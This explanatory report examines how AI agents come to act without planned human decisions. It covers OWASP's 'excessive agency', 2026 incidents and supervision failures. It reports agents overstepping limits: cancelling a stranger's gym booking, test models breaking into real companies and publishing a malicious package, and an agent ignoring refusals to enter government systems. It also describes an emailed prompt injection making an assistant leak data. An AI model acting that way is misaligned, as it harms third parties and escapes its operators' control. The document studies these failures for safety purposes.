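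OpenClaw, whose first code dates from November 2025, is the best-known wrapper of 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes it as an open-source agent tool that runs on the user's own device and works with several messaging platforms. Willison's *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called such programs a new layer on top of agents that takes scheduling, tool calls and persistence further. Karpathy liked the concept but was wary of running OpenClaw.

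A typical user connects OpenClaw to a commercial model, gives it access to files and accounts, and sends it instructions through WhatsApp. A personal assistant is more useful the more it can access, so users have a reason to give it access to nearly everything. Some users reported that their agents deleted whole codebases or emptied inboxes, according to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*.

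Giving an agent a new permission can change the effect of an earlier one. In an early case from January 2026, a software engineer in North Carolina had OpenClaw compile a news digest and send it to him at 5:30 every morning. He then gave the agent access to iMessage. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that the agent sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also wrote to random contacts. Whatever went wrong inside the software, the agent could message his contacts without his approval.

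OpenClaw's developers meant it to act on its own, so its autonomy is planned in general. But each user assembles a different system from the parts they supply, and neither the developers nor the company that trained the model has assessed that particular system. Any assessment is left to the user, who may have spent only an afternoon installing it.

### Too much function, permission or autonomy

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, calls much of this problem "excessive agency". *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the term as a vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever caused that output. OWASP gives three root causes of the vulnerability.

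| Cause | OWASP's example | The same fault at the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | A tool for reading documents can also change and delete them | The ordering tool can also close the supplier account |
| Excessive permissions | A tool that only needs to read a database logs in with an identity that can also write to it | The agent uses a login that can order for every branch |
| Excessive autonomy | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm | The agent submits orders of any size without approval |

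A tool's functionality is the set of actions it offers the model, while its permissions are the requests the other system will accept from it. A bakery could stop a model from closing its supplier account by leaving the "close account" function out of the tool, which would work even if the tool had the owner's password, or by giving the tool a login from which the supplier refuses such requests.

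OWASP also warns about tools that a developer tried out, replaced and left connected. Knight Capital made a similar mistake when it left Power Peg on its servers. Leftover tools are riskier with a language model because it can call any tool in its list that seems useful, without anyone setting a forgotten flag.

One of OWASP's scenarios resembles the email assistant. An assistant needs to read a person's mailbox to summarise new messages, but its mail tool can also send. An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards private information to the outsider. The developer could have prevented this with a tool that only reads mail, with a login that only permits reading, or by requiring the user to press "send" on every message. With either read-only option, the assistant cannot send, so there is nothing to decide. The "send" button lets the user decide again, but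 it works only if they read what they are sending. Limiting the number of messages per hour would reduce the damage without preventing it.

OWASP recommends that other systems enforce permissions instead of relying on the model to judge what it may do. For example, a $500 limit on the bakery's supplier account holds whatever the model writes, while an instruction such as "never spend more than $500" is only one part of the text that influences the model's output.

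Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's (2026) new list of risks, which drew partly on research into thousands of real incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* summarises the new entry using the same three causes.

Excessive agency overlaps only partly with unplanned autonomy. Of its three causes, only excessive autonomy removes a decision. The other two determine how much damage the system can do once the decision is gone. OWASP also measures excess against the application's intended operation, so a developer has to know what that is. The email assistant from the first section would pass most of these checks, because it needed to send mail and had permission to do so, and the employee had chosen the setting.

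### Four incidents from 2026

The following incidents all involved software built as an agent, so none is as clear a case of unplanned autonomy as the email assistant, whose makers thought they had built a drafting aid. The incidents differ in how much of the autonomy people had planned.

| Incident | What people meant the system to do alone | What nobody planned | Was the autonomy unplanned? |
|---|---|---|---|
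| Meta Muse sale, September | Answer buyers and negotiate | That permission to reply would let a stranger be invited to the seller's home | Partly |
| Gym booking, reported in August | Book classes for its user | That it would remove another customer | Mostly planned, with no stated limits |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July to September | Attack machines in a sealed environment | Any contact with the real internet | The agent was planned, but its reach was not |
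| Medicare portal, June | Research public statistics | Entry into non-public systems | No, a planned agent exceeded its scope |

#### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard he had listed for CA$15 on Facebook Marketplace. Meta had launched Muse on 8 September and designed it to be more proactive and run longer than a chatbot, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse agreed on a deal, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup between 8 and 10 in the evening, all without the knowledge of Robb, who was out.

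The buyer arrived at about 9:15. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply saying that Robb was there, and at 9:38 he left, according to the screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Muse then sent him an apology from Robb's account.

Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, but he thought Muse would still ask before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he learned, after going through the activity with Meta, that the permission covered a reply template containing his address. A Meta executive said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls".

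Both accounts can be true. Meta's permission applied to a type of action, sending a message, while Robb was thinking about consequences. A Marketplace message can answer a question about the keyboard's colour, but it can also conclude a sale or reveal to a stranger where somebody lives. Meta requires approval for every purchase, but that rule did not help Robb, who was selling. Meta's separate security agent might not have helped either, because it checks Muse's actions against the permissions the user has granted, and Robb had granted permission to send messages.

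Meta planned for Muse to negotiate. The combination of a standing permission, a template with an address and an automatic "I'm here" looks unplanned, though Meta has not published what it assessed before launch. Robb says the company intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

Robb afterwards told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and Muse replied that it would. But this was only an instruction to the model. If "Allow Always" stayed on, a buyer's message could still lead to an invitation without anyone having to approve it. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

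#### The gym class

An Australian who works for a company that sells AI products was trying out OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude model. He asked it to book a gym class that usually filled up quickly. The agent found that the gym's booking software did not enforce its own rules, and booked classes much further ahead than customers were supposed to. He was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether he could move up. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, describing this as a test, and reported that he was now third. When he told it to undo the change, it could not (The Indian Express, 2026). He then had it write to the software supplier about the flaw.

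The user had only asked a question, but the agent acted on it. A person asked whether to cancel somebody else's place would probably have said no, but nothing in the set-up made the agent stop and ask. The user had deliberately installed an agent to make bookings, so its autonomy was planned. He had not told it what to leave alone, perhaps because most people would not realise that a booking assistant could cancel other customers' places.

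The gym's website also showed members limits that the underlying system did not enforce, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*. That had presumably been good enough as long as members booked by clicking on the page.

The evidence is limited to the user's account and the agent's messages, and the user has since taken down his blog post about the incident. No regulator or police force has publicly confirmed an attack.

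#### Tests that were connected to the real internet

Before releasing its models, Anthropic tests how well they can break into computers. In some of these tests, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran it. The model's instructions set no limits on where it could look.

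Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated systems, then stopped when it recognised that one of them belonged to a real company. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

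Anthropic had planned for the models to act as agents and expected them to work alone for hours in a sealed environment. Their connection to strangers' computers was an accidental integration, and nobody had assessed its hazards because nobody knew it existed. Anthropic had described a boundary to the models but had not checked that it was there.

#### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on healthcare when it ran into obstacles on an Australian government website. It then entered non-public parts of the Medicare statistics service and reached three other government systems. The service holds aggregate figures and is separate from individual claims, according to Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient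 records or credentials, Mint reports.

OpenAI had meant the agent to search for the statistics by itself, so its autonomy was planned. Unlike the models in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, it could reach the site without an accidental connection. But it had no permission for what it did, unlike Muse.

### Whether the model or the people were at fault

Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as tasks, tools or access. In his view, much of what people call autonomy is an agent filling in details they left unspecified. In the Los Angeles Times report, Veronica Rivera, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, similarly compared using an agent to giving somebody your keys and a to-do list. The risk depends on what access the user gives the agent.

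Others put more weight on models' behaviour. Thickstun sees the incidents as an alignment problem, in which a system successfully pursues its objective in a way its operator did not intend. The security expert Bruce Schneier compared agents to a genie that grants a wish in an unwelcome way, and called the gym booking a perfect example. Thickstun cautions against treating every incident as "rogue AI" and notes that AI companies gain from hype, but Schneier replies, in effect, that similar behaviour has appeared in too many separate tests to be a publicity stunt.

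In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, because the models had been given false information about their surroundings. It withdrew that explanation in September because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It found instead that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

The September assessment is unusually helpful because Anthropic's researchers went back to points in the recorded runs, changed one thing and let the model continue.

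| What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Gave Mythos 5 stronger hints that the internet was real | At one point, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before |
| Told Mythos 5 plainly that a system was on the public internet | It never continued by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
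| Reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came immediately before, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty | It did so every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone |

The same models mostly stopped when their instructions included a plain statement and a way out, which supports those who blame the set-up. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

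The results for hints suggest the opposite. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged this about 1% of the time. So the evidence was available, but the model discounted it while working on its task. The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, was also partly luck. When the researchers reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

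Models also behave differently in the same surroundings. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. This gap suggests that the set-up does not fully explain the behaviour. The figures are not reliable predictions, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models did harm only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated.

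In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration, and the model still took unauthorised actions, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The institute found such actions in 10 of 122 runs, though some of its tasks were misconfigured and could not be completed as expected.

Nobody has published comparable experiments for the other three incidents. In the keyboard sale, the evidence suggests that the permission was the main cause, because Muse stayed within what "Allow Always" technically covered. A more cautious model might still have asked before giving out an address. Muse also seems to have suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum for another item. Meta acknowledged that this was the agent's error, and no permission setting would excuse it.

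Responsibility for the gym booking is harder to assign. The user made an ordinary request and the software had no proper checks, but the agent tried its idea on a real customer. In the Medicare case, the agent ignored the site's refusals, which counts against the model. OpenAI treats staying within scope as a model property it can test before release, and it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model fell short on scope and authorisation. It has also restricted internet access and strengthened isolation for similar tests, so it is not relying on better model behaviour alone.

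Who is liable may also depend on what people identify as the cause. According to IBTimes UK, the Australian offences that might apply to the gym booking require proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. The user had asked only for a place in a class. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer quoted by Live Science, doubts that a company could avoid responsibility by saying its AI had acted on its own.

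## Whether connected systems can form an agent nobody built

Each incident in the previous section began with one agent that somebody had switched on. When programs from many organisations respond to one another, they may produce joint behaviour that nobody started. The best-documented example is the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which predates language models. Share prices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

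### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the crash is CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff at the US futures and share regulators. Traders were already nervous that day because of the European debt crisis. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

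At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished the sale in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

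Other companies' programs were the buyers in these trades. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so they soon had to sell. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

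| Time (Eastern) | What happened | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling | The index is already down for the day |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, holding about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 | The E-Mini falls about 3%, as does SPY, a fund that tracks the same index |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth, trading over 27,000 but adding only about 200 to their holdings | The E-Mini falls a further 1.7%, to its low for the day |
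| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds | The E-Mini steadies when trading resumes, then rises |
| From about 2:45 | Many firms' share-trading systems pause themselves | Some shares trade at a penny and others at $100,000 |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes | The E-Mini is rising rapidly |
| About 3:00 | Buyers and sellers have returned | Most shares are back at realistic prices |

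The 9% rule used volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, but volume also included contracts that high-frequency traders were passing among themselves. Suppose each contract the program sold led to *m* contracts of trading in the same minute. Ignoring all other trading, the rule then required:

Next minute's sales = 0.09 × m × this minute's sales

The selling would speed up by itself whenever *m* exceeded about 11. In the final seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each contract they added to their holdings.

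The pause was also automatic. The exchange's software stops trading when a chain of automatic orders would move the E-Mini by more than six index points. Traders can still enter or cancel orders during a pause, and an auction sets the price at which trading restarts. This pause lasted five seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to work out what is happening, but buyers' orders arrived in that time. The exchange's operator, CME, told the Senate Banking Committee (2010) that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second before the pause and rose more than 40 points in the three minutes after it.

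Trading firms had built pauses into their share-trading systems so that people could assess the situation. These people wondered whether the prices were errors or whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Some firms offered worse prices and many withdrew. Stopping for a human decision was prudent for each firm, but it left the remaining sellers with almost nobody to sell to. Ordinary investors' stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level, kept arriving. Some traded against "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that market makers post because they must always quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

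By the path test, a route ran from the fund's hedge to a small investor's sale at a penny, and no step needed anyone's approval once the fund had started its program. Each program was automated by design, but nobody had designed or assessed the route. The route resembles a chain of features inside one product, except that different companies owned the links.

#### Disagreement about the cause

The times and prices come from trading records, but researchers disagree about what caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed E-Mini trades from every account on that day and the three days before. They found that as prices fell, the relationship between holdings and price changes stayed the same for high-frequency traders but changed for slower market makers. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the 75,000 for sale.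 In an earlier version, first issued in 2010, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had contributed to the crash without causing it. If so, the most active programs did roughly what they did every day, and testing each one on an ordinary day would have revealed little. The joint report drew partly on a draft of this study, so the two are not independent evidence.

Kirilenko and colleagues also describe competing accounts. One study found abnormal order flow hours before the crash, and another suggested that the usual link between futures and share prices had broken down. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never sent orders for immediate sale, but researchers who examined its trades found that about half of its orders were for immediate sale. In April 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation,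 including the use of "spoofing" algorithms just before the crash, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. If spoofing contributed much, part of the crash began with one person's plan, but the other programs' reactions were still unplanned.

### Was the market an agent?

People often say that a market panicked, as though it were a single being. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, offer a more exact way to decide whether a whole system counts as an agent. They say that a system has "functional agency" if it meets three conditions:

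1. **Action generation.** It can produce actions towards some objective, using information from its environment.
2. **Outcome model.** It can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
3. **Adaptation.** When that relationship changes, it can change its behaviour so as to keep or improve its progress towards the objective.

Functional agency comes in degrees. An autonomous car models how steering will change its position, while a human can also imagine what would have happened after a different choice. A thermostat has no functional agency, because it follows fixed thresholds and cannot adapt if, for example, the heater starts to cool the room. The definition does not require consciousness. It also concerns only how a system chooses means, so a system can qualify even if a person sets all its goals.

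The fund's program met the first condition because it sold contracts towards a target. It did not meet the second because, as the regulators describe it, its rule did not represent how its sales would affect prices. It adjusted its selling speed to trading volume only in the way a thermostat adjusts heating to temperature.

The market as a whole seems to fail the first condition. The fund wanted to sell, high-frequency traders wanted to hold very little and arbitrageurs wanted to profit from price gaps, so the crash served no objective they shared. The five-second pause offers a rough check, because an agent trying to lower prices would have continued afterward, but prices rose. The fund's program did have an objective, and it kept selling for more than five minutes into the recovery.

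Someone could instead treat finding prices at which buyers and sellers agree as the market's objective. Its recovery by 3:00 would then look like adaptation. But people at trading firms did much of the adapting when they checked their data and returned to the market, so the agent would be partly made up of people, as markets always have been.

The flash crash was therefore a case of unplanned autonomy without a collective agent. Programs took consequential actions that nobody had decided on, and they didn't need a common goal to do it. An engineer who checked connected systems only for signs of a hidden purpose would miss such hazards.

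Miehling and colleagues argue that a system made up of people, fairly simple language-model agents and their surroundings can have more agency than any of its parts, for instance by becoming better at reasoning about causes. They support this with research from biology, psychology and other fields. Theirs is a position paper, so the claim is a theoretical argument and not a finding about agents in use.

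### Emergent capabilities and emergent goals

A group can gain a capability without gaining a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two in its account of "emergent agency". It calls a behaviour emergent if the whole exhibits it but no part does when viewed individually. A termite colony can build a mound but a single termite cannot, so building mounds is an emergent capability. A goal is emergent if attributing it to the group helps to predict what the group will do. Assuming the goal of building a mound predicts a colony's behaviour well but a single termite's badly.

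One example of a dangerous capability involves three narrow AI systems, which plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. Someone who reviewed only the predictor would see a program that returns numbers. Connecting the three creates a control loop in which each test result guides the next attempt, and the combined system might design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone. The combined system doesn't need a goal of its own, because a person could choose the target.

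As an example of an emergent goal, they imagine moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out unwanted posts, but together the bots steadily shift users' political views. Such a goal would be hard to tell from a side effect. One test would be to change the network so that the bots' usual actions no longer shifted users' views. If the bots then found another way to shift them, it would be useful to describe the bots as having a goal. If the shift stopped, it was probably a side effect.

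Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of collective agency speculative. They knew of no examples among advanced AI agents, and of none anywhere that posed an obvious risk. Simple robots modelled on termites have built large structures without central coordination, which shows that the effect is possible in machines. Hammond and colleagues discuss the flash crash separately, under destabilising dynamics, a category that suits a feedback loop with no goal.

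Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which models achieved more together than alone. Jones and colleagues tested a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one with its safeguards removed. Each produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time on its own, but the success rate was 43% when the work was divided between them. Hammond and colleagues treat this as an accumulation of abilities rather than emergence. The attack also depends on a person giving each model the part it can do and won't refuse, so the purpose comes from that person.

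### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of emergent capabilities to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. Its "patchwork" hypothesis is that AGI may first appear as a network of limited agents with complementary skills, rather than as a single model.

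They illustrate this with a financial report. One agent assigns the work, a second searches for company filings and news, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then assembles the report, which none of the four could have produced alone. In this example somebody built the coordinating agent, so the system is an ordinary planned product. The unplanned version would have no coordinator, or would gain one later. Agents would find one another through shared communication standards and borrow or buy the skills they lacked.

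Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect this. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and connect them. An agent could form gradually from these connections, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for distributing tasks. It might go unrecognised for a while, because developers normally test one model at a time. People could even be part of the network, doing narrow jobs towards objectives it sets.

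The hypothesis is about future networks, and no observation has confirmed it yet. One of its premises is also weaker now. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not handle software tasks longer than about three hours. Single models now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a network is less likely to reach general ability well before its best member does. The economic argument still holds, since connecting a cheap specialist can be worthwhile even when a better generalist exists.

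### A model in which only the coordination changes

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how a population of agents could organise itself without a coordinator. In the model, agents meet in pairs, and each either goes ahead or defers. Two coding agents that could both edit the same file face a similar choice. The table gives the payoff to the first agent.

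| | The other goes | The other defers |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent goes** | −1 | 6 |
| **The agent defers** | 2 | 3 |

If both always deferred, each would earn 3, but either could gain by going instead. Without a way to coordinate, the agents can settle into choosing each option at random half the time. Each then earns only 2.5 on average, but neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. If one always went while the other deferred, they would average (6 + 2) / 2 = 4, but they have no way to agree on who goes.

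In the model, each agent carries a record of its past choices that others can partly see. When two agents meet, the one whose record leans more towards going goes, the other defers, and both records are updated. A small accidental difference can grow into a lasting role, or it can fade as old choices drop out of the record. Which of these happens depends on the "loop gain", Λ. For one type of encounter:

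Λ = (2β / γ) × η × (1 − ρ) / σ × u

Here β is how strongly choices affect the record, and γ is how fast the record fades. The agents interpret what they see with skill η, and what they see has noise σ. The standings of paired agents have correlation ρ, and the convention that links standing to roles has strength u. If Λ is above 1, differences grow faster than they fade and the population divides into roles.

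Suppose a platform pairs its agents at random, so that ρ is 0, and Λ is 0.6. No roles form. The platform then starts pairing the highest-standing agents with the lowest, which brings ρ close to −1. The factor (1 − ρ) roughly doubles, so Λ rises to about 1.2 and roles appear. No agent has changed, so testing each one alone would give the same result as before. The agents' suppliers would have no update to reassess, because only the matching service was updated.

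Coordination cannot make up for agents that are too weak. Even with the best pairing and u set to 1, roles form only if η is greater than σγ / 4β. "No change in any agent" therefore applies to populations whose agents are already good enough and lack only better coordination.

The model also assumes that:

- encounters reward complementary choices, not matching ones;
- records persist, and agents present them honestly;
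- the population is very large and its members meet often, with new partners each time;
- the kinds of encounter are fixed in advance.

Puelma Touzel solved the equations and ran simulations, including one with 2,500 simulated agents, but did not test the model on language models. He expects language-model agents to depart from rational choice in ways the theory does not capture, and he proposes experiments in which they could play these games. He also cites a growing number of cases in which groups of deployed agents began using message boards to share strategies and divide up work, though this coordination does not show that the threshold exists.

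Even if it does, dividing into roles is a modest achievement. Two agents that take turns with a file are better organised, but the pair has no model of outcomes beyond those its members already have. Puelma Touzel treats the organised population as the collective in the patchwork hypothesis, but his equations do not show that such a population would have general intelligence.

### Whether talk of agency hides who is responsible

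Loris Degioanni remarked that an agent's autonomy begins with something a human hands it. A broader objection is that AI systems have no agency of their own, alone or in groups. On this view, people give the systems their goals, connect them and profit from them, so calling a network an agent draws attention away from the organisations responsible.

The flash crash supports this view. Saying "the market crashed" leaves out a series of choices by companies. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Barclays Capital had supplied the algorithm, but Waddell & Reed set the parameters and so chose to ignore price. Other firms decided when their systems would pause, and market makers or exchanges posted the stub quotes. The regulators explained the whole event without referring to a collective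 agent. Miehling and colleagues also concede part of the objection, since functional agency excludes choosing one's own goals, and they note that AI researchers apply much looser conditions to machines than other fields apply to people.

However, calling a system a functional agent describes how it behaves and leaves open who is to blame. If a group of bots found new ways to shift opinion whenever somebody blocked the old ones, an engineer would need to know that, whoever was legally responsible. Companies show that a group can act as an agent while individuals remain responsible. A company can pursue a goal that few of its employees share, and a court can hold it liable without excusing its managers.

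Listing the organisations involved may not settle who is responsible either. Tomašev and colleagues refer to a "problem of many hands", in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them accountable. In the Knight Capital case, the SEC could point to one firm's poor controls. But on 6 May 2010, a fund hedged its shares with a widely used type of algorithm, and other firms prudently stopped trading when prices made no sense. Each could defend what it did, and none had the job of checking how their actions would combine.

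The objection is therefore right about responsibility, but it does not rule out collective agency. A company has directors and assets, but a loose network of agents has neither, so blaming the network would leave victims with nobody to sue. Where the agents share a platform, the duty to check the combination would most obviously fall to its operator. In Puelma Touzel's model, the operator controls nearly every factor in the loop gain except the agents' own skill. He adds that the operator has little incentive to watch for a sudden change, because it gains from better coordination while others bear the consequences of missing the change.

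Markets have no single operator. CME could pause the E-Mini, but it did not run the stock exchanges, where the most extreme prices appeared. After the crash, the SEC introduced automatic trading pauses for all S&P 500 shares. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds again diverged from the value of their holdings, and Encyclopedia.pub describes the new rules as inadequate to protect investors that day.

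## How human supervision fails and what hazards follow

The trading pauses introduced after the flash crash give people time to decide, but they help only if people use that time to make a decision. The path test from the first section has the same weakness, because it counts any step that waits for a person as a human decision point. Suppose the company with the email assistant never turns on automatic sending, so the employee must press "send" on every reply. After six months of good drafts, the employee presses it without reading them. A diagram of the system would still show a decision point between drafting and sending, even though customers are receiving messages that nobody has read.

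People supervising a system can misread what it is doing, trust it over other evidence, stop watching it or approve its requests out of habit. An approval is a real decision only if the person knows what the system is about to do and might refuse.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person misjudges which mode a system is in and so expects the wrong behaviour. Much of the research comes from airline cockpits, where an autopilot has many modes and can switch between some of them by itself. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots during a one-hour flight in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the display of active modes. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was on, or notice when the automation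 changed mode. Some looked at the display but did not work out what the new mode meant for the aircraft.

Coding agents now have modes too. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic check reviews each command in place of the user. Some users have also written rules that allow a whole class of commands, such as any Python program, which can do almost anything on a computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode sets these broad rules aside, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A user who leaves auto mode to approve commands by hand may therefore let Python programs run with no check.

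### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave university students a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended responses. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to point out, compared with about 3% for students who had only the gauges. Students with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

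The participants were students in a laboratory, so the effect may be smaller among professionals with more at stake. Even a weaker effect could remove a decision point from the email assistant. Suppose the supplier's only change is to add a green tick to drafts that the software rates as safe. The employee reads the unticked drafts more closely but stops reading the ticked ones, which then go out without a person's judgement.

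### Loss of vigilance in the Uber test car

People also find it hard to keep watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber's engineers intended the car to do all the driving on routes they had mapped, while an operator behind the wheel watched the road and took over in an emergency. Because the car's autonomy was planned, the crash is evidence about human supervision rather than unplanned autonomy.

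NTSB investigators analysed video from a camera that faced the operator. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same road. At the road's 45 mph limit, a car travels more than 500 metres in that time.

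| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will cross the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
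| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses emergency action for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Continues to suppress emergency action | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Uber had added the one-second suppression because its software sometimes detected emergencies that did not exist, and braking hard for each false alarm would have been dangerous. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. If the danger remained, the car braked hard only when braking within a set limit could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. The car travelled about 19 metres during the suppression.

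An alert at the start of that second would probably not have been enough for this operator. About 19 minutes before the crash, she had taken 3 seconds to take control after the system warned her that it was disengaging. In the crash, the system first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, so the design depended on the operator already watching. Herzberg was in clear view for at least 5.6 seconds, and NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

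The 34% figure describes one person on one night, and watching television at work is misconduct as well as a lapse of vigilance. Uber banned phone use, and the operator had completed its three-week training. But she had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, so an ordinary trip gave an operator little to do. The investigators considered her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system because it usually works. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule. It rarely checked videos of its operators unless somebody had reported a problem, and it kept no count of its checks, so the share of operators who were distracted is unknown.

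#### From two operators to one

When the operator began her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to drive, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that made recording events simpler, and having one person per car allowed it to run more cars.

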